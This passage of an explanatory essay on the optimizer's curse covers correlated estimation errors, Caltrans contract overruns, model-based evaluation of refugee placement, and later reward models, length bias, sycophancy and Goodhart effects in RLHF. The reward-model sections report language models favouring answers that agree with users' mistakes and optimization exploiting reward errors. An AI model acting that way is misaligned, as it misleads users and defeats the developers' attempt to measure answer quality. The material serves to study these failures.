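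The algorithms rely on averaging. To evaluate one shop site, for example, an algorithm can average the estimates for many sets that contain it, each with a different combination of other sites. Ten other sites give 1,024 combinations, so if the errors are of similar size, the average has about 1/32 of the noise in one estimate. Every set contains the site being evaluated, so the average still reflects what that site adds.

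Averaging works here because the sets have related true values but independent errors, and it fails when the sets also share the same error. Suppose one of 100 sites is worth 1,000, the rest are worth 1 each, and a set is worth as much as its best site. If the estimate for every set that contains the valuable site is too low by a factor of 1,000, all sets appear to be worth 1. Averaging over the sets that contain the valuable site also gives 1, because they all have the same error, so no algorithm can do better than guess which sets contain it.

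Small errors can also make it infeasible to guarantee a good choice. Hassidim and Singer prove that if errors of up to, say, 10% can follow any pattern, no algorithm that checks a feasible number of sets can guarantee more than a tiny share of the best value. With n items, that share shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so it is around 0.1% for a million items. In their proof, the valuable items form a hidden group. Almost any set an algorithm tries contains about the expected number of these items, so an estimate that gives all items equal credit is nearly right. The estimates reveal the difference only for sets with unusually many or few hidden items, and an algorithm is extremely unlikely to try one.

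The guarantee returns if sets share errors only when they differ by a few items. The algorithm then adds other items in bundles instead of one at a time, so that the sets it averages differ by enough items to have independent errors. For large k, this works even if sets that differ by up to about √k items share errors. A firm choosing a launch date faces the same problem. Averaging the estimates for 14 and 15 March removes almost none of an error that changes slowly over the year. Estimates for more distant dates share less error, but they are useful only if those dates still have similar true values.

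### When structured error is harmless or helps

Errors correlated with true value can also improve a choice. If the owners of good cars were the ones who repainted them, so that error and true value had a correlation of 0.8, the buyer's car would be worth 1.40 on average, twice as much as with independent noise. She would still be more disappointed, because she would overestimate good cars by so much.

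A small bias does little harm, even when bad cars have fresher paint. For different values of b, the table compares the choice among ten cars when the correlation is −0.8 with the choice under independent noise of the same variance.

| b | True value, error follows the paint | True value, independent noise | Disappointment, error follows the paint | Disappointment, independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
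| 0.25 | 1.51 | 1.49 | −0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.38 | −0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 1.09 | 0.49 | 1.09 |
| 2 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

A small bias of this kind makes good cars look a little worse and bad cars a little better, which pulls the estimates together but mostly preserves their order. Even an evaluator who halves the difference between each car's value and the average still ranks them all correctly, and the winner turns out better than its estimate.

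Majka and El-Mhamdi found a similar effect for normal variables when the errors vary less than the true values. Among options whose estimates exceed a very high threshold, the average true value is higher if errors and true values are negatively correlated than if they are independent, because an option has to be better to reach the threshold when the error lowers its estimate. In the row for b = 0.5, the buyer gets a car worth 1.38 on average with either kind of error. With independent noise it is worth 0.34 less than she expected, and with the paint error it is worth 0.34 more.

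## Two measured cases: highway contracts and refugee placement

The car buyer's choices are easy to judge because the example gives every car's true value. Real decision makers usually learn only what their chosen option was worth, so they have to infer the pattern of their errors from incomplete records. Researchers have tried to do this for highway contracts in California and refugee placement in the United States.

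### Systematic bias and selection bias

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö split the expected disappointment, which they call total bias, into two parts. Imagine that someone corrects the estimates until each one is conditionally unbiased, and that the decision maker then chooses again. Selection bias is the disappointment that remains, and systematic bias is the rest:

systematic bias = total bias − selection bias

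(In their paper a disappointment is a negative number, because they subtract the estimate from the true value.)

In the earlier example of ten equally good options whose estimates share an upward bias of half a standard deviation, selection causes 1.54 of the 2.04 standard deviations of disappointment, or 75%.

A constant bias cancels in every comparison, but if the biases differ between options, removing them can change which option wins, and not always for the better. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give an example with twenty options, whose true values all average zero:

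| | Ten accurately estimated options | Ten poorly estimated options |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true values | 4 | 1 |
| Average overestimate | 2 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation of the remaining error | 1 | 10 |

The best option is probably one of the accurately estimated ones, since their true values vary more. But the random errors in the other ten estimates are so large that one of those ten wins about 88% of the time. Removing the biases lowers the accurate estimates by 2 and the poor ones by only 0.1, so a poorly estimated option then wins about 93% of the time. The average true value of the chosen option falls by 0.40, from about 1.1 to about 0.7, because the bias had partly offset the effect of the unequal noise. The winning estimate falls by only 0.27, so the disappointment grows as well. A decision maker who ignored the ten poorly estimated options would get about 6.0 on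 average.

### Why records of the winners mislead

Many organizations compare forecasts with results only for the projects they carried out. The average shortfall in these records is the total bias. An analyst who fits a standard regression to the records will attribute the whole shortfall to systematic bias, because the records omit the options that were not chosen.

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö simulated 100 decisions with three to ten options each. The true values had a standard deviation of 1, every estimate was 0.2 too high on average, and the random errors had a standard deviation of 0.5.

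| | Correct figure | Estimated from chosen options only | Estimated with the losing options included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average true value of all options | 3.00 | 4.01 | 3.00 |
| Average overestimate | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Systematic share of the disappointment | 44% | 100% | 49% |

The last column comes from expectation–maximization, a statistical method for handling missing data. Here the missing data are the true values of the losing options. The method starts with a guess at the average and spread of the true values and of the errors. From these it calculates what each losing option was probably worth, given its estimate. It then recalculates the averages and spreads from the completed data, allowing for the uncertainty in the filled-in values, and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing. The losing estimates help because they show how estimates are distributed across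 all options, not just the winners. In this simulation, the estimates average 3.2 over all options but about 4.5 over the winners.

The distinction matters when a firm wants to know whose forecasts to distrust. In another simulation, six business units compete for money 500 times, each with its own average bias and amount of random error. Records of the winners alone exaggerate every unit's bias, most of all for the units with the noisiest estimates. One unit whose estimates are unbiased appears to have the third-largest bias, so a firm that penalized its units on this evidence would be penalizing that unit for random error.

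### California's highway contracts

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö applied the method to 5,610 contracts that the California Department of Transportation (Caltrans) awarded between 2000 and 2014. Contractors submitted 32,619 bids for them, about 5.8 per contract. Caltrans normally awards a contract to the lowest bidder, so the estimate is the bid, the true value is the final cost, and a disappointment is a cost overrun. The winning bids totaled $24.88 billion and the final costs $27.65 billion, an overrun of $2.77 billion, or 11%.

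Bids for the same contract can differ because one contractor is really cheaper than another or because some bids are further from the final cost. To separate the two, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö used the 131 contracts that attracted only one bid. These contracts involved no selection among bids, so the gap between bid and final cost shows the errors directly. The typical bid was about 3% too low, and the errors had a standard deviation of about 13%. They assumed that the same figures apply to contracts with several bidders, and on that basis estimated the average and spread of the true costs for each contract.

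They then corrected the winning bids in two steps. Raising every bid by 2.7%, to remove the average error, would have reduced the overrun from $2.77 billion to $2.10 billion. A Bayesian correction for the fact that each of these bids had won would have reduced it further, to $0.25 billion.

| Source of the overrun | $ billion | Share | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic bias | 0.67 | 24% | 0% to 45% |
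| Selection bias | 1.85 | 67% | 49% to 82% |
| Unexplained | 0.25 | 9% | 3% to 20% |

The intervals are wide partly because the error figures are based on only 131 contracts. The intervals account for sampling error, but not for the possibility that the model is wrong. The model assumes, among other things, that the errors in competing bids are independent.

### Quantities that every bidder shares

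The way Caltrans collects bids makes it doubtful that their errors are independent. As *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2007) describes, state engineers list the items a job needs, such as tons of asphalt, and estimate the quantity of each. Contractors bid a unit price for each item, and the total bid is the sum of each price times the estimated quantity. Caltrans later pays mostly for the quantities actually used, which almost never match the estimates. If an engineer underestimates the asphalt, every bid for that contract is therefore too low.

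The next table adapts an example from Bajari and colleagues. The engineers expect 25,000 tons of asphalt and 10,000 square yards of sidewalk, but the job takes 30,000 tons and 7,000 square yards. Each total also includes $250 for rumble strips.

| | Contractor A | Contractor B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per ton of asphalt | $25.00 | $26.50 |
| Price per square yard of sidewalk | $9.00 | $5.00 |
| Bid, at the estimated quantities | $715,250 | $712,750 |
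| Payment, at the actual quantities | $813,250 | $830,250 |
| Overrun | $98,000 | $117,500 |

Caltrans awards the job to contractor B and pays $17,000 more than it would have paid contractor A. A $98,000 overrun common to both bids does not affect the choice, but an additional $19,500 overrun on B's bid reverses the ranking. That additional overrun may be deliberate, because a contractor who expects the job to need more asphalt than estimated can raise its asphalt price and lower its sidewalk price without changing the total bid.

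Such skewed bids seem to matter less than the example suggests. Caltrans can reject a bid with very lopsided prices, and it can renegotiate prices when a quantity is off by more than 25%. Bajari and colleagues estimated that skewed pricing had only a modest effect on bids. Disruption from changes to the plans had a larger effect, and in the published version of the study, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) put its cost at 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid. If most contractors charge similar prices for asphalt, most of the error from a wrong quantity estimate is the same in every bid.

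That affects how much of the overrun selection can explain. A shared error that is zero on average has no effect on which bid wins, but it does make the errors in the 131 single-bid contracts larger. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö's model treats all of that error as if it differed from bidder to bidder. The earlier formula for options of unequal worth gives a rough idea of the consequences:

expected disappointment = e_n × B / √(A + B)

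B is the variance of the private errors, and A is the variance of the real differences between contractors. A + B is the variance of the bids within a contract, which can be measured from the data without any assumption about correlation. If the errors of two bidders have correlation ρ, then B is 1 − ρ times the error variance in the single-bid contracts, and the disappointment due to selection shrinks in the same proportion.

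| Error correlation ρ | Overrun due to selection ($ billion) | Share of total | Unexplained ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.85 | 67% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 33% | 1.18 |
| 0.75 | 0.46 | 17% | 1.64 |

These figures are inferred from the structure of the model. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö do not report them, and nobody has measured ρ for these contracts. If ρ is high, something else must account for the unexplained part. For example, the engineers may underestimate quantities more in contracts with several bidders than in contracts with one.

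The small unexplained share in the published result doesn't rule this out, because Vilkkumaa and Liesiö estimated each contract's average true cost partly from its own final cost. When a job needs more asphalt than planned, the final cost is high for a reason that would have raised any bidder's cost. Their method can treat the contract as one with high true costs whose winner bid too low, and so count part of a shared error as selection.

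They also tried a version that Caltrans could use before the work is done, which replaces the estimated average cost with the engineers' own cost estimate. It would have cut the overrun to $0.63 billion. That gives the selection account some support, because the engineers' figures use the same quantities as the bids and so can't correct for errors in those quantities. But it isn't decisive, because moving low bids up toward a higher figure shrinks the overrun whether the contractors bid too low or the quantities grew.

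How close together the bids are would be a better test. If errors were independent with a standard deviation of 13%, bids for the same contract should typically vary by at least that much, even among equally efficient contractors. In the version for use before the work is done, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö treat contracts with less variation as ones where all bidders have the same true cost. Some of these may instead be contracts where the bidders share most of their error. (With five or six bids the observed spread is itself quite noisy, so the test would need many contracts.)

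Vilkkumaa and Liesiö list the assumption of independent estimates among the limitations of their study and note that correlated estimates would reduce selection bias. They add that nobody can estimate the correlations from records in which each decision has a single winner, though records of decisions with several winners would help. They suggest shares as a good test case because investors can see how shares they didn't buy performed.

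Vilkkumaa and Liesiö argue that penalties for biased forecasts would do little if only 24% of the overrun is systematic. If much of the share attributed to selection actually comes from quantity errors common to all bids, better surveys before bidding would make budgets more accurate but would seldom change which contractor wins. None of these figures measures regret, because the losing contractors' final costs are unknown.

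### When a model grades its own choices

Highway contracts at least end with a final bill. Often analysts use a model to find a better policy and then use the model again to predict how much the policy will gain. Bastani and colleagues call this model-based evaluation. Its error has a simple form:

predicted value of the policy = true value + average error of the model for the actions the policy picks

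A common safeguard is to split the data, using one half to choose the policy and the other to fit a new model that evaluates it. This protects against errors that come from chance in the sample, because the second model's chance errors are unrelated to the choice, but it doesn't protect against errors that both models make.

If ten equally good options are estimated with normal errors of standard deviation 1, the winner's estimate is 1.54 too high on average. A fresh estimate of the winner is right on average if none of the error recurs, but still 0.77 too high if half of the error variance recurs in every sample. In general, splitting the data removes only the part of the overestimate that comes from errors that don't recur.

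Recurring errors can arise because the model has the wrong shape, which statisticians call misspecification. The treatment example described earlier, where analysts fit a straight line through zero to a benefit that peaks at 100 and then falls to zero, is of this kind. Suppose the benefit rises and falls in straight lines, with the peak at intensity t₀, and the data cover all intensities t from 0 to 1 evenly. The least-squares slope is the average of t times the benefit, divided by the average of t²:

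slope = [100 × (1 + t₀)/6] / (1/3) = 50 × (1 + t₀)

The slope equals the benefit that the line predicts at full intensity, where the real benefit is zero.

| Location of the peak, t₀ | Typical error of the line | Predicted benefit at full intensity | True benefit at full intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38 | 75 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 95 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 5.8 | 99.5 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 1.8 | 99.95 | 0 |

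As the line becomes more accurate overall, it overstates the benefit by more. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that it is unusual for a benefit to collapse as suddenly as it does in the last two rows, but they argue that models with many variables leave more room for small regions of large error.

### A bias that returns in every sample

A more flexible model can avoid misspecification, but analysts usually regularize it by adding a penalty that keeps its coefficients small so that it doesn't fit noise. Bastani and colleagues show that this penalty can produce a recurring error even when the model has the right form.

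In their example, an agency can place refugees in location A or location B. A person's outcome depends on a trait x, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, and the location makes no difference. If the effect of x is 10, the truth is

outcome = 10·x + noise

The analysts don't know this, so their model also lets the effect of x differ between locations. With t = 1 for B and t = 0 for A, it is

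outcome = β₁·t + β₂·x + β₃·t·x

The agency has sent nearly everyone to B. For those people t is 1, so x and t·x are the same number, and the data show only that β₂ and β₃ add up to 10. Ridge regression, a standard form of regularization, penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients. That sum is 100 if β₂ is 10 and β₃ is 0, but 50 if both are 5, so the fitted model divides the effect equally.

The predictions are still right for people in B, but for people in A the model uses only β₂ and predicts half the true effect. Someone with x = −1 would have an outcome of −10 in either place, but the model predicts −10 in B and −5 in A. It therefore recommends A for everyone with a negative x and predicts an average gain of about 2.0, when the true gain is zero.

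A new sample from the same agency would again contain few people in A, and ridge regression would divide the effect the same way. Splitting the data or refitting the model to resampled data gives nearly the same false gain each time, so the result looks reliable. If the share of people in A stayed fixed, enough data would correct the error. In Bastani and colleagues' proof, that share shrinks as the sample grows, and the false gain persists even though the model's average prediction error goes to zero.

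In both examples, the error depends on a feature of the option. That feature is the intensity of treatment in the first example and the combination of location and trait in the second. Random assignment in the historical data doesn't prevent either error.

Model-based evaluation is common. Bastani and colleagues searched the journal *Management Science* for papers from 2015 to 2024 that estimate a model, use it to optimize a decision and report an improvement. Of the 55 papers they found, 53 evaluated the improvement with the same type of model they had used to optimize the decision, and 35 of those used the very same model. The usual justification, given in 25 papers, was that the model predicted accurately. Four papers fitted a separate evaluation model to held-out data. The survey counts results that are open to this kind of error and does not establish how many of them are wrong.

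### A simulation in which placement cannot help

Resettlement agencies in the United States assign many refugees to locations according to capacity. Several research teams have proposed assigning them by predicted employment instead, and report that this would raise employment by 22% to 75%. Bastani and colleagues simulated the problem to test whether model-based evaluation could produce such figures when there is no real gain. Their simulation has 43 locations and refugees whose ages, education and countries of origin follow published statistics.

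They set each person's chance of finding work to the average of a personal score and a location score. Under this rule, rearranging people cannot raise their average chance of finding work as long as every location is full. Suppose Ana's score is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.2, while one city scores 0.6 and another 0.2. With Ana in the better city, their chances are 0.7 and 0.2, which add up to 0.9. If they swap, their chances are 0.5 and 0.4, which also add up to 0.9.

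Each run trained a model on 33,000 past placements and used it to assign 1,000 new refugees. Model-based evaluation estimated gains of around 60%, although the true gain was zero. The estimated gain was largest for gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and smaller for a penalized regression (LASSO) and for random forests.

Bastani and colleagues also evaluated the assignments with models fitted to resampled versions of the training data. This removed most of the false gain for the random forests, some of it for the boosted trees, and none for the penalized regression. They attribute the last result to misspecification, since the penalized regression reproduces the same wrong predictions each time. The comparison can't cleanly separate recurring errors from chance, because the resampled data overlap with the original data and share some of its chance errors. The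 ranking of the three methods also depends on the settings, and with other settings the penalized regression and the forests had larger errors than the boosted trees.

Inverse probability weighting can evaluate the algorithm without relying on the model's predictions. It uses only people whom the agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them, and weights each of these matches by the inverse of its probability. A match in a location that receives 1% of refugees therefore counts ten times as much as one in a location that receives 10%. If past assignments were random, the result is unbiased for all practical purposes, whatever errors the model makes.

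But matches are rare. With 43 locations of equal size, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would match by chance. If a third of them found work, the standard error of that rate would be about ten percentage points, or nearly a third of the rate itself. In the simulation, too, the weighted estimates were right on average but too noisy to be useful. Bastani and colleagues think this is typical of problems with a moderate amount of data, where there is enough to fit a model that passes the usual tests but not enough to check the results it predicts.

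The simulation shows that the evaluation method can produce a large estimated gain where none exists. It can't show how much of a gain estimated for real refugees is false, because the researchers chose the rule that generates its outcomes. They do not conclude that the proposed placements are useless.

### The refugee data, evaluated again

Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, whose 2018 study was one of those criticized, replied with new calculations in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026). They evaluated the placements their 2018 study had proposed, using inverse probability weighting and two "doubly robust" methods, which start from the model's prediction and correct it by the errors the model made on the matched refugees. They then repeated the exercise with new models and all the agency's placements from 2016. The table gives the estimated gain in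 employment in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The actual employment rate was about 34% in both sets of data.

| Method of evaluation | Original data and models | 2016 data, new models |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own prediction | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Doubly robust, known assignment probabilities | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
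| Doubly robust, observed match rates | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |

The model's predictions are not consistently higher than the others, and Bansak and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's curse did not drive their original results. The evidence for some real gain is fairly good, since the doubly robust method with observed match rates gives an interval above zero in all ten versions of the analysis, which vary the data, the assignment procedure and the treatment of small locations.

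The evidence that the model predicted the gain accurately is weaker. In the original data, the doubly robust estimate with known probabilities is consistent with a true gain anywhere from −4.5 to 23.6 points, so the prediction of 13.2 could be too high by almost 18 points or too low by about 10. In the 2016 data, the observed match rates narrow the possible error to about 6 points in either direction, which is still most of the predicted gain of 8.4.

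The ten versions use two overlapping groups of arrivals, so a lucky set of matches in one version will usually recur in others. They therefore don't count as ten separate confirmations. Six of the 30 intervals extend below zero, and the estimates from inverse probability weighting range from 1.6 to 20.7 points.

The two teams also disagree about what regularization does. In Bastani and colleagues' ridge example, the penalty makes locations look different when they aren't. Bansak and colleagues suggest that it had the opposite effect in their models. If some refugees really do better in certain places, a penalty that pulls predictions toward the average makes those differences look smaller than they are. The model can still find good placements while understating their benefit. Which effect dominates depends on how large the real differences are and which coefficients the penalty shrinks.

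A randomized trial avoids the problem because it compares the jobs that people actually found. Switzerland has been running one since 2020 with GeoMatch, the placement tool that grew out of this research. Stanford reports that roughly half of the asylum seekers in the trial get a recommendation meant to maximize their chance of employment after three years, while the rest follow the usual procedure. According to the Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch* page, the trial includes more than 1,000 families, and the three-year outcomes were not yet ready to analyse when the page was written.

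## Reward models and other learned value estimates

Refugee placement algorithms choose the location with the highest predicted employment, and chatbot developers use predictions in a similar way to choose among answers. A language model can write many answers to the same prompt, and developers rank them with a second model, called a reward model. They usually train it on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. The reward model gives each answer a score, which is the value estimate. The true value is how good the answer really is.

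The simplest use of these scores is best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Developers can also use the scores to train the language model to write high-scoring answers more often, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that a larger n makes a good answer more likely but may also make it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

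Even with perfect scores, the gain from a larger n is limited. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if quality is normally distributed, the best answer's average lead over a typical one grows only as fast as e_n.

AI researchers usually discuss these errors under Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms behind it. The closest to the optimizer's curse is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting the highest value of an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidate is probably a good player, but not as good as their height suggests.

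### A constant that comparisons cannot determine

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into the chance that a person prefers one answer to another. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then

chance that y₁ is preferred to y₂ = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance. Now add a constant c(x), which can differ between prompts, to the score of every answer to prompt x:

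[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The constant c(x) cancels in every comparison, so scores of 102 and 101 fit the data exactly as well as scores of 2 and 1. More comparisons don't help determine c(x).

The term c(x) adds the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt, so it does not change which answer best-of-n selection returns. It does not change the ideal result of RLHF either. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Adding c(x) to every score multiplies all these products by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Doubling every score also leaves the best-of-n choice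 unchanged, but it changes the result of RLHF because it has the same effect as halving β.

Between two prompts x and x′, the constants remain:

[r(x, y) + c(x)] − [r(x′, y′) + c(x′)] = r(x, y) − r(x′, y′) + c(x) − c(x′)

The training comparisons provide no information about c(x) − c(x′). A developer who keeps every answer scoring above 3, whatever the prompt, may therefore keep poor answers to some prompts and discard good answers to others.

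The constants can also mislead people who measure a reward model's biases. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method for removing the correlation between score and length. The method reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 over all answers to a set of open-ended prompts. But best-of-n selection compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newest of the five reward models had negative correlations after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

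### Uneven overestimates in Q-learning

Researchers had met the difference between even and uneven errors earlier, in programs that learn to play games. In Q-learning, a program estimates the value of every action in every state of the game, meaning the total reward it can expect from then on. After each move it adjusts the estimate toward

reward + γ × highest estimate among the actions in the next state

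where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Because the formula takes the highest estimate, the result tends to be too high.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that overestimation from picking the highest value estimate doesn't require independent errors. Suppose m actions are equally good, the errors in their estimates add up to zero, and the average squared error is C. The highest estimate is then too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1, this minimum is 1/3, which occurs when nine estimates are too high by 1/3 and one is too low by 3. With independent normal errors of similar size, the highest estimate would be too high by about 1.5 on average.

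Van Hasselt and colleagues would not expect the program to play any worse if all values were too high by the same amount, because the actions would keep their order. In practice the errors differ between states and actions, and the updates spread them. Even an error shared by all the actions in one state can cause a wrong choice one move earlier. Suppose moving left leads to a state worth 10 and moving right leads to a state worth 12. If every action in the left-hand state looks 5 points too good, the program would still choose correctly once it got there, but it would value that state at 15 and so move left when it should move right.

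Van Hasselt and colleagues found overestimates in all 49 Atari video games on which they tested DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. Their alternative, Double DQN, chooses the next action with the current network and values it with an older copy. It raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human tester's, on a scale where random play scores zero. DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its values, so not every overestimate hurt performance. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy. The older copy comes from the same network, so the two can share errors.

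### Scores that depend on length

A reward model's score can also rise with a feature of the answer, such as its length, as in the model b·x_i. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from length. They trained language models on three tasks, grouped the answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word), and compared scores before and after training within each bin. The difference within a bin is the gain that length doesn't explain. They also repeated the training with a reward that depended only on length, and used language models to judge the resulting answers against the original model's.

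| | Web questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the original, reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the original, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On web questions, RLHF more than doubled answer length, while the judges preferred the new answers only 58% of the time. The judges may favour long answers, so the real improvement could be smaller. But length can't fully explain the win rates. The length-only reward, which had a target length, produced answers of 118 tokens that won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight original answers gave 141 tokens and won only 48%.

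Developers have since tried to remove this bias, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they had a wrong answer, a short correct answer of about 170 words and a padded correct answer of about 480 words. An older reward model ranked the correct answer above the wrong one more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected the training data to avoid favouring length, did so less often when it was padded. For these newer models, b is negative.

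### Lists, jargon and agreement with the user

A reward model's high score for a feature is an error only if people value the feature less. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared reward models with people on the same pairs of answers. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon, and then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

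For list formatting, reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in only about 15% of pairs. Annotators also favored lists in the reward models' training data, choosing the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. For jargon and vagueness, the models' choices differed from the majority's in over 50% of pairs. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model.

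The results for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, depend on the test. Bharadwaj and colleagues used prompts that express an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy, and found that reward models favoured flattering answers about as often as people did. Language models used as judges favoured them much more often, in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Fein and colleagues took factual questions for which the reward model already ranked the answers correctly, and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models then favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. The second test is better evidence of an error, because the right answer doesn't depend on taste.

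All five reward models also scored answers lower for expressing uncertainty, so averaging their scores would not remove that error.

Written principles don't necessarily prevent a bias. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model compared answers according to a document that explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward model with a separate coefficient for each listed feature, which makes b directly visible, and the coefficient on sycophancy was positive.

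### How selection amplifies a feature

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived an exact formula for what best-of-n selection does to a feature. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's mistake and 0 if it doesn't, and let u be the share of possible answers that score no higher. Then

change in the share of agreeing answers = n × Cov(g, u^(n−1))

For large n, u^(n−1) is close to zero except for answers near the top, so only the highest scores matter. Suppose 10% of the possible answers agree with the user, and half of these make up the top 5% of scores while the other half make up the bottom 5%. Their average rank is then the same as that of the other answers.

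| Number of answers, n | Chance that the selected answer agrees with the user |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 64 | 96% |

A test that compared average ranks, or that used best-of-2 selection, would find no bias at all.

Shapira and colleagues also measured the effect, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. When they applied best-of-n selection to a language model's ordinary answers, a larger n made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The direction of the error therefore varies from prompt to prompt, and selection made the answers more truthful on most prompts.

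### What happened to quality

Biases in a reward model don't always do much damage. Fein and colleagues removed the part of the score related to length and applied best-of-64 selection to mathematics problems. The share of correct answers, averaged over the five reward models, rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Before the removal, the correlation between score and length within a prompt averaged only about 0.08.

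Lamparth and colleagues found a larger effect when they tried to correct for length during training. They trained a small language model with RLHF and subtracted up to 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. As the penalty rose from zero to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The share of correct answers to open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Scores on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, training left factual accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the loss.

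The length penalty is itself a feature-dependent bias, with a negative b. It also discourages expressions of doubt, because they add length. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, because suppressing one feature shifts optimization pressure onto a correlated one.

They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule this out, even if the testers know the true value of every answer. In the proof, the same reward model and correction get identical test results in four cases that differ only in the original language model, but the correction improves the trained model in only two of them. Similarly, in the used-car example, the same error of 2x did good or harm depending on how paint and true value were related. The relation between the error and true value can be different among a language model's own answers than in the test set.

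### When the worst case is no gain

*Embedded Agency* says regressional Goodhart "seems like the easiest form of Goodhart to beat", and suggests using Bayesian reasoning to account for the error in the proxy. It treats extremal Goodhart as a greater concern, because strong optimization can lead to unfamiliar cases where the proxy and the goal are no longer correlated.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the effect of selecting for high scores depends on the distribution of the errors, even when they are independent of true value. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. Suppose someone selects only answers that score above a threshold and keeps raising the threshold. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the average true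 value of the selected answers rises without limit. If the errors have sufficiently heavy tails, much heavier than those of true value, that average eventually falls back to the average of all answers.

In the next table, the true values follow a standard normal distribution. The heavy-tailed errors exceed any number x above 1 with probability 1/x³. Their variance is 0.75, lower than the normal errors' variance of 1.

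| Share of answers selected | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.03 |

A very high score requires an extreme error, an extreme true value, or some of each. When errors are heavy-tailed, a single huge error is by far the most likely explanation, so the score provides almost no information about the true value.

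RLHF's penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't solve this problem. The penalty is based on KL divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of answers have changed. Suppose scores have the same heavy tail, and training raises the share of answers scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%. The average score rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15 because 99% of the answers still come from the same distribution as before. Raising the share of answers scoring above a million to 0.001% also adds at least 10 to the average, with a divergence of about 0.0003. A model can therefore reach any average score with almost no penalty and without becoming more useful.

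Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, but it is no worse than not optimizing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when too much optimization is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful.

### When selection does active harm

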